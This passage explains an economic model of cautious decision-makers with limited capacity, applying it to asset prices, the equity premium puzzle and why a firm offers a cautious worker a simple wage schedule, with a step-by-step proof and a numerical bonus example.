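The bottom of the range rises with capacity, as in the proposition, but the top falls. The proof does not account for the fall because it assumes that her value has a single slope at zero holdings. A higher capacity raises her value for every holding other than zero, which makes the slope steeper for purchases and flatter for short sales. Banning short sales would not determine a unique price either, since she would then hold nothing at any price of 0.90 or above.

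The result is easier to defend if the asset is in positive supply, as company shares are. Somebody then has to own it, and if the supply is small, the price must be close to L(r). A maxmin investor behaves in much the same way. If the expected payoff ranges from 0.90 to 1.30 across her priors, she neither buys nor sells at prices in that range.

Valenzuela-Stookey presents the proposition as an explanation of the equity premium puzzle. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott pointed out in 1985 that American shares returned about six percentage points a year more than safe government debt, far more than the standard model could justify with plausible risk aversion. Caution raises the premium, and in the table it does so even though total income carries no risk. But Valenzuela-Stookey does not estimate the size of this effect. With the payoffs assumed here, a capacity of about 6 would produce a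 premium of six points. That capacity depends on the assumed range of payoffs, because doubling the width of the range doubles the gap between the expected payoff and the lower bound.

### Why a cautious worker gets a simple contract

The 2020 working paper applies the model to a firm that cannot observe a worker's effort. The firm pays a wage that depends on output, and the worker's effort determines how likely each level of output is. She chooses her preferred effort given the wage schedule. Valenzuela-Stookey shows that if she is cautious and has capacity N, the firm's best schedule needs no more than N different wages.

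Let w be any schedule, and let a be the effort that the worker chooses under it.

1. Replace w with a simple lower bound, calculated for effort a. The new schedule, ŵ, has at most N wage levels and never pays more than w.
2. At effort a, she values ŵ exactly as much as w, because a cautious person values any act at its simple lower bound.
3. At any other effort, she values ŵ no more than w, because it never pays more.
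4. She preferred a to every other effort under w. Her value for a has not changed and her values for the alternatives have not risen, so she still chooses a.
5. The firm gets the same effort and pays no more. If w had more than N levels that could occur under effort a, the firm pays strictly less on average.

If effort a makes some outputs impossible, the firm can keep the old wages for those outputs. The schedule may then have more than N wage levels, but a worker who exerts effort a can receive at most N of them. The firm might keep those wages, for instance, to punish an output that only a lazy worker could produce.

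Suppose a worker with capacity 2 produces output that is uniform between 0 and 1 if she tries hard, and between 0 and ½ if she does not. She is risk-neutral and has a fixed cost of trying hard. Under a piece rate that pays her the whole output, she values the wage at 0.25 if she tries and 0.125 if she does not. The firm can instead pay a bonus of ½ when output is at least ½ and nothing otherwise. She still values the wage at 0.25 if she tries, but at zero if she does not. The bonus cuts the firm's average wage bill from 0.5 to 0.25 and doubles her incentive to try hard.

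Luca Anderlini and Leonardo Felli explained simple contracts in 1994 using a similar measure of complexity, but, as Valenzuela-Stookey notes, they essentially required contracts to be simple. In Valenzuela-Stookey's model, the firm may offer any pay schedule and chooses a simple one because the worker places no value on the details. If the worker were Reckless, the firm would instead offer a complicated schedule with a jump in pay at the top.

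The theorem assumes that the firm knows the worker's capacity. In the example, a worker with capacity 10 would value the piece rate at 0.45 and the bonus at 0.25, so she might turn down a contract designed for someone with capacity 2. Piece rates and sales commissions, which can pay a different amount for every level of output, are common, but the model can account for them only if workers have a high capacity, when the firm gains little from simplifying. If output is uniform between 0 and 1, replacing the piece rate with its simple lower bound saves the firm 1/(2N) on average for a worker with capacity N, which is 0.25 for capacity 2 but only 0.025 for capacity 20.
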